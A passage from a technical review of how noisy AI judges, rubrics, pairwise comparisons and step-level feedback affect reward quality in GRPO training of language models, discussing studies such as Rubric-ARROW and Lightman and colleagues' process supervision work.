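With $\rho = 0.39$, one judgement becomes slightly better than two in the earlier case. The correction matters more when outputs are very expensive. Suppose an AI agent works for hours on a research report that costs 100 times as much as a judgement, and the two variances are equal. The best number of judgements per output is ten if their errors are independent, seven if $\rho$ is 0.39, and two if it is 0.95. The formula leaves out systematic bias because neither more outputs nor more judgements would reduce it.

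### What experiments suggest about spending on new outputs

Yin and Shi's results are consistent with the formula, though they weren't designed to test this. Training on all their pairs with one verdict each produced about as good a policy as training on the smaller set where two judges agreed, and it needed half as many verdicts.

Choosing which outputs to judge may help more than judging the same ones repeatedly. Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on maths solutions and gave priority to wrong solutions that an earlier model had rated highly. They estimate that each label was 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution. They used an answer key to identify the wrong solutions, which a developer working on essays wouldn't have. That developer could still ask people to judge the essays on which a cheap judge and a better one disagree.

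Extra outputs also help after training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a judge read several complete answers to each question and picked the best. Its choices beat a single answer in all 32 settings, and the average gain grew from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 with 40. A different model measured the gains, so they aren't just the result of picking answers that the judge's noise had scored too high. But the experiment didn't test whether spending the same money on judging fewer answers more carefully would work better.

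Sampling more outputs for the same prompt may reduce noise only up to a point. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), a mathematical study of long processes inspected only at the end, finds a correlation of about 0.49 between the results of different attempts at the same maths problem. With that correlation, even a very large number of attempts carries only about as much information as two independent ones. The correlation probably arises mostly because some problems are easier than others. It limits how well a developer can estimate a policy's overall success rate from a few problems, but it matters less for GRPO, which compares outputs for the same prompt and so subtracts out the difficulty they share.

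### Rubrics as many small judgements

A rubric replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. To test whether this makes a better reward, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, a language model read a reference answer and then wrote a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. GPT-4o-mini then judged 16 outputs per prompt.

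One study compared two ways of using a rubric. In the explicit version, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion and a formula combines the verdicts. In the implicit version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best overall. Compared with a judge that gave a rating without a rubric, it improved the policy's score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond, in relative terms.

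A smaller experiment, with training on HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others, helps separate the rubric's effect from the reference answer's.

| What the judge used | Policy's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the prompt and the output | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
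| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric helped about as much as a reference answer, and combining the two helped more. The rubric format itself seems to matter, not just the knowledge a stronger model puts into it, because the policy still reached 31.9% when Qwen-7B-Instruct wrote the rubrics without reference answers. However, rubrics have an advantage on HealthBench because it also marks answers against rubrics. The smaller gain on GPQA Diamond is less open to that objection because that test has an answer key.

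Using one generic rubric for every prompt, with criteria such as being concise and free of errors, did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt. The exact weights mattered less. The score was 37.2% with labels marking criteria as essential, important or optional, and 38.8% without them.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with judges of different sizes.

| Judge | Policy's score without a rubric | Policy's score with one | Gain in points |
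|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |

The rubric helped every judge, especially the smallest. The paper concludes that rubrics make results more consistent across judge sizes, but the evidence is weak. The scores range over 2.9 points with rubrics and 3.4 without, and the difference comes from one poor result for the smallest judge. With rubrics, that judge produced a better policy than judges two and four times its size, which looks more like variation between training runs than a real effect. The improvement in the smallest judge's policy is still encouraging, because a smaller judge is cheaper to run, which leaves more money for generating outputs.

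### Why the criteria's errors don't cancel completely

Averaging one judge's verdicts on separate criteria reduces noise somewhat as averaging the verdicts of several judges does. Suppose a rubric has eight equally weighted criteria, and the error in each verdict has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors are independent, the error in the average has a standard deviation of 0.11. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.16, and the eight verdicts reduce noise only as much as 3.3 independent ones would.

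Averaging over criteria can also shrink the real differences between essays. If essays that meet one criterion are no more likely to meet the others, the spread of true scores shrinks by the same factor as the independent noise, and the ratio of signal to noise doesn't improve. The ratio does improve if good essays tend to meet many criteria, or if narrow questions are easier to answer than broad ones. The implicit version works even though the judge gives only one score, which suggests that averaging isn't the main benefit of a rubric and that having a list of what to look for may matter more.

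Errors on different criteria correlate because the same judge reads the same text for all of them. A judge impressed by an essay's confident tone may credit the essay with a clear position and with answering an objection that it only mentions. Putting all the criteria in one call can make this worse. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, became more lenient on every part of the rubric when it scored all the criteria together, with the largest increases near the start and middle. Batching had much less effect on a larger judge, gpt-oss-20b.

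Scoring each criterion in a separate call produced better policies in ten of 16 comparisons and gave fewer ties. However, with 7.5 criteria per rubric, it also multiplies the number of calls by about seven. For a judge as capable as gpt-oss-20b, the difference in the trained policies was usually too small to justify the extra calls. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish errors in applying a rubric from faults in its design. Separate calls don't fix design faults, such as a missing criterion.

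### True or false, or a rating from 0 to 10

A judge can mark each criterion true or false, or rate from 0 to 10 how well an output meets it. The same study trained two small policies, each with two different judges, and tested them on four sets of medical and science questions. Ratings produced a better policy than true-or-false answers in 10 of the 16 comparisons.

That is weak evidence on its own, since 16 coin tosses would produce at least ten heads 23% of the time. But ratings won seven of eight comparisons with gpt-oss-20b, the better judge, and only three of eight with Qwen2.5-3B. The largest gain with gpt-oss-20b was on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, where the score rose from 0.557 to 0.589. That gain was larger than the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was about 0.01, but many of the other differences were within the normal variation between runs.

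One likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts. If essays A and F both meet two of three criteria, true-or-false verdicts give them the same score even if A answers the main objection much more fully. GRPO then can't use that difference to train the model. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight training set-ups, and in seven they also reduced the share of groups in which every output had the same score.

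More accurate verdicts did not reliably lead to better policies. With gpt-oss-20b, switching to ratings usually improved training even though it lowered the judge's accuracy in all four settings. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority of three stronger models on whether an output meets a criterion. But GRPO depends on how the outputs in a group compare with each other, and a judge can get more individual verdicts right while telling those outputs apart less well. A developer choosing between judges should therefore measure how often each one correctly ranks outputs from the same policy, and it also helps to count ties.

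The study's results on written critiques call for some caution about small differences. Policies did best in 12 of 16 settings when the judge gave its verdict and then explained it in a critique. A judge like Qwen2.5-3B doesn't reason before giving its verdict, so a critique written afterwards can't affect that verdict. Any advantage over giving the verdict alone must come from the wording of the request or from chance.

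### Comparing outputs with each other

A judge that reads two essays side by side doesn't need a stable idea of what a score of 7 means. If it is strict on a particular call, it is strict with both essays. Comparisons also avoid most ties. However, they require many more calls. Eight essays form 28 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 56 calls, compared with eight for separate scores.

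*Rubric-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a large difference between comparing responses directly and scoring them separately. With rubrics written by GPT-4.1-mini and applied by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, direct comparison matched known preferences 71.3% of the time, averaged across ten sets of comparisons, and separate scoring matched them 42.1% of the time. The second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the test probably counted ties as errors. When Qwen3-8B both wrote and applied the rubrics, the gap was only 1.6 points.

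The paper's own method is meant to use as little compute as separate scoring while still learning from comparisons. It trains a judge on pairs of responses with known human preferences. The judge scores each response $n$ times, and training rewards each individual score that falls on the correct side of the other response's *average* score.

To see why the average helps, suppose the judge's scores for the two responses vary around means that are $\Delta$ apart, with independent bell-curve noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between one score and an average of $n$ scores has variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/n$. Jiang and colleagues prove that the chance of getting the order right is therefore

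$$J_n = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}\right)$$

If $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, this probability is 76% when a single score is compared with another single score, 81% when it is compared with an average of four, and at most 84% however many scores go into the average, because the noise in the single score remains. Averaging four scores on both sides would give 92%, but the method has to reward each of the judge's evaluations separately, so it can't average them all together.

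$\Delta$ is the gap between the judge's average scores for the two responses, which need not match the gap in quality. If the judge scores the worse response higher on average, $\Delta$ is negative and more averaging makes the wrong order more likely. Averaging is still useful during the judge's training, because a more reliable estimate of the judge's current preference makes it clearer what needs correcting. When the trained judge scores a policy's essays, nobody knows the right order, and averaging would only make the judge's mistakes more consistent.

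On the ten sets of comparisons, the trained judge averaged 73.1% accuracy, compared with 69.3% before this stage of training and 70.1% for an earlier rubric-based judge. A majority vote over five runs raised its average to 75.6%. Five votes also improved three other judges by 0.8 to 2.9 points. The judge wrote a new rubric as well as new verdicts in each run, which may explain why repetition helped more here than in most of Yang and colleagues' tests. Still, the trained judge was more accurate with one run than it had been with five runs before this stage of training (72.0%), and training is done once, whereas voting requires five runs for every output.

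These gains aren't a direct test of the theorem, because Jiang and colleagues didn't train a version without the averaging. They did test another part of the method, which replaces each yes-or-no verdict with the judge's probability of "yes" minus its probability of "no". On one dataset, this correctly settled 98 of 140 ties, compared with 63 using random numbers. On another, it correctly settled 68 of 115, compared with 67 using random numbers, so a judge's probabilities don't always help settle close cases.

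The trained judge also produced a better policy than the untrained one. With GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on instruction-following and chat tests rose from 56.1 to 65.4 using the trained judge and to 63.6 using the untrained one. The paper reports no policy trained on the five-vote scores, so it is unclear whether their extra accuracy would also improve the policy.

### Marking the steps

Process supervision addresses a different problem, which is that even a perfectly accurate score for a finished output doesn't show which part was good. The early studies used maths, where people can usually agree on whether a step is correct.

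Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each step in grade-school word problems. Judging only the final answers produced about as many correct answers and took less labelling. But according to the conference version, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, reducing faulty reasoning behind correct answers required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that had learned to imitate it. Their best methods cut final-answer errors from 16.8% to 12.7%, and reasoning errors among solutions with correct answers from 14.0% to 3.4%.

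Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000 across 75,000 solutions. They trained one reward model on the steps and another on the final answers, then used both to select the best of 1,860 solutions per problem. The solution selected with the step-based model was correct for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the answer-based model. The most common answer was correct for 69.6%.

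The two models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a cleaner comparison at a smaller scale, with a large reward model in place of human labellers. Step feedback gave better results with every amount of data. The researchers' explanation is that most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so marking the first mistake gives the model much more information than only marking the solution wrong. They didn't train a policy with either reward model, and they say it is unknown how far the result extends beyond maths.

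### Is outcome feedback harder to learn from?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that it need not be much harder. In their setting, an output's total score is the sum of hidden scores for its steps. A learner looks for the step scores that best explain the totals, then uses them to estimate how well a new policy would do. With $n$ outputs of $H$ steps each, the error in that estimate is at most proportional to

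$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of possible scoring rules and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some step in some situation and how often the policy that produced the data did.

The number of outputs needed therefore grows as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially. "No harder up to polynomial factors" can still mean much more data. For a fixed error and fixed coverage, the bound rises a thousandfold when a task goes from 10 steps to 100.

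Coverage is the main issue for language models. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make a certain kind of choice at each of 20 steps, a complete sequence of those choices is about a million times as likely. $C$ can stay near 2 if many different routes lead to the same situations, because the old data will include plenty of examples of each situation. But if a "situation" is all the text written so far, two different openings never lead to the same one, and $C$ can be as large as the ratio for whole outputs. The theorem is therefore useful for text only if one can treat many different drafts as equivalent.

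Emadi studies tasks where coverage gets exponentially worse with length, and reaches a much more pessimistic result. Each later step blurs the evidence about earlier ones. If a fraction $\eta$ of the evidence survives each step, then telling a good step $t$ from a bad one, using only final outcomes, takes at least about

$$n \approx \frac{1}{\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2}$$

outputs, where $\Delta^2$ here measures how easy the two are to tell apart immediately after the step. Solving for the distance gives a "critical horizon" of $\ln(n\Delta^2)/\ln(1/\eta)$ steps. With a million outcomes, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.9$, a learner can evaluate steps up to about 110 before the end. With $\eta = 0.7$, it can go back only 32.

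Noise in the final judgement shortens this horizon only slightly. A judge that reverses a pass-or-fail verdict at random 10% of the time preserves $(1 - 2 \times 0.1)^2$, or 64%, of the evidence, which shortens the horizon by about four steps when $\eta$ is 0.9. A majority of three independent verdicts would restore three of those steps. A check halfway through the task halves the longest distance between a step and the next piece of feedback. A few checks during a project with several hundred steps can therefore help far more than a panel at the end, though a six-paragraph essay is probably too short for this to matter.

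Both papers leave out much of what makes essays difficult. The main theorem of Jia and colleagues assumes exact total scores. Random errors would mostly increase the data needed, but the learner would treat a consistent bias toward length as part of quality. An essay's quality may also not be the sum of its paragraphs' scores. Emadi's predictions closely matched simulated chains of steps, but those chains were built to satisfy the assumptions, and the tests on real language models were small and used grade-school maths.

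### When the steps are subjective too

Dividing a subjective task into steps doesn't make the judgements objective. Whether a paragraph is good is as much a matter of taste as whether the whole essay is good, and it may be harder to judge, because a paragraph can look irrelevant until the conclusion shows why it was there. Even in maths, Lightman and colleagues had to screen their labellers and required only 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels.

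Some evidence suggests that unfinished work is harder for AI judges to assess. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* also tested beam search, in which a judge repeatedly scores partial answers and keeps only the most promising. With Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, this did worse than letting the model write one answer, at every budget tested. With up to 20 continuations at each step, beam search scored 51.0 with one judge and 54.8 with another, compared with 55.1 for a single answer. In the same study, choosing among complete answers never did worse than a single answer. However, beam search helped on medical questions at larger budgets, and it can fail for reasons other than poor judging of partial answers, such as discarding too many alternatives early.

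Noisy checks also lose part of their advantage. In Emadi's model, a check that is wrong at random 20% of the time preserves 36% of the evidence. With $\eta = 0.9$, that is like moving the check ten steps further away. This loss matters little if the final outcome is 100 steps away, but a noisy check two steps before the end would be less informative than an accurate final judgement.

If one judge marks every paragraph, its errors will also be correlated. A dislike of informal prose would lower the scores of all six paragraphs in an informal essay, and their average would be no fairer than a single overall score. The paragraph scores could still show which parts the judge disliked most, so the policy would get more precise feedback about the judge's taste.

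Step feedback should reduce noise when it replaces a matter of taste with something people can check. The policy writing the essay on driving charges might look up traffic counts, summarise a study of another city and calculate the cost to commuters. Judges with access to the sources should disagree much less about each of these steps than about the finished essay. But someone still has to read the whole essay to judge whether its argument is persuasive.
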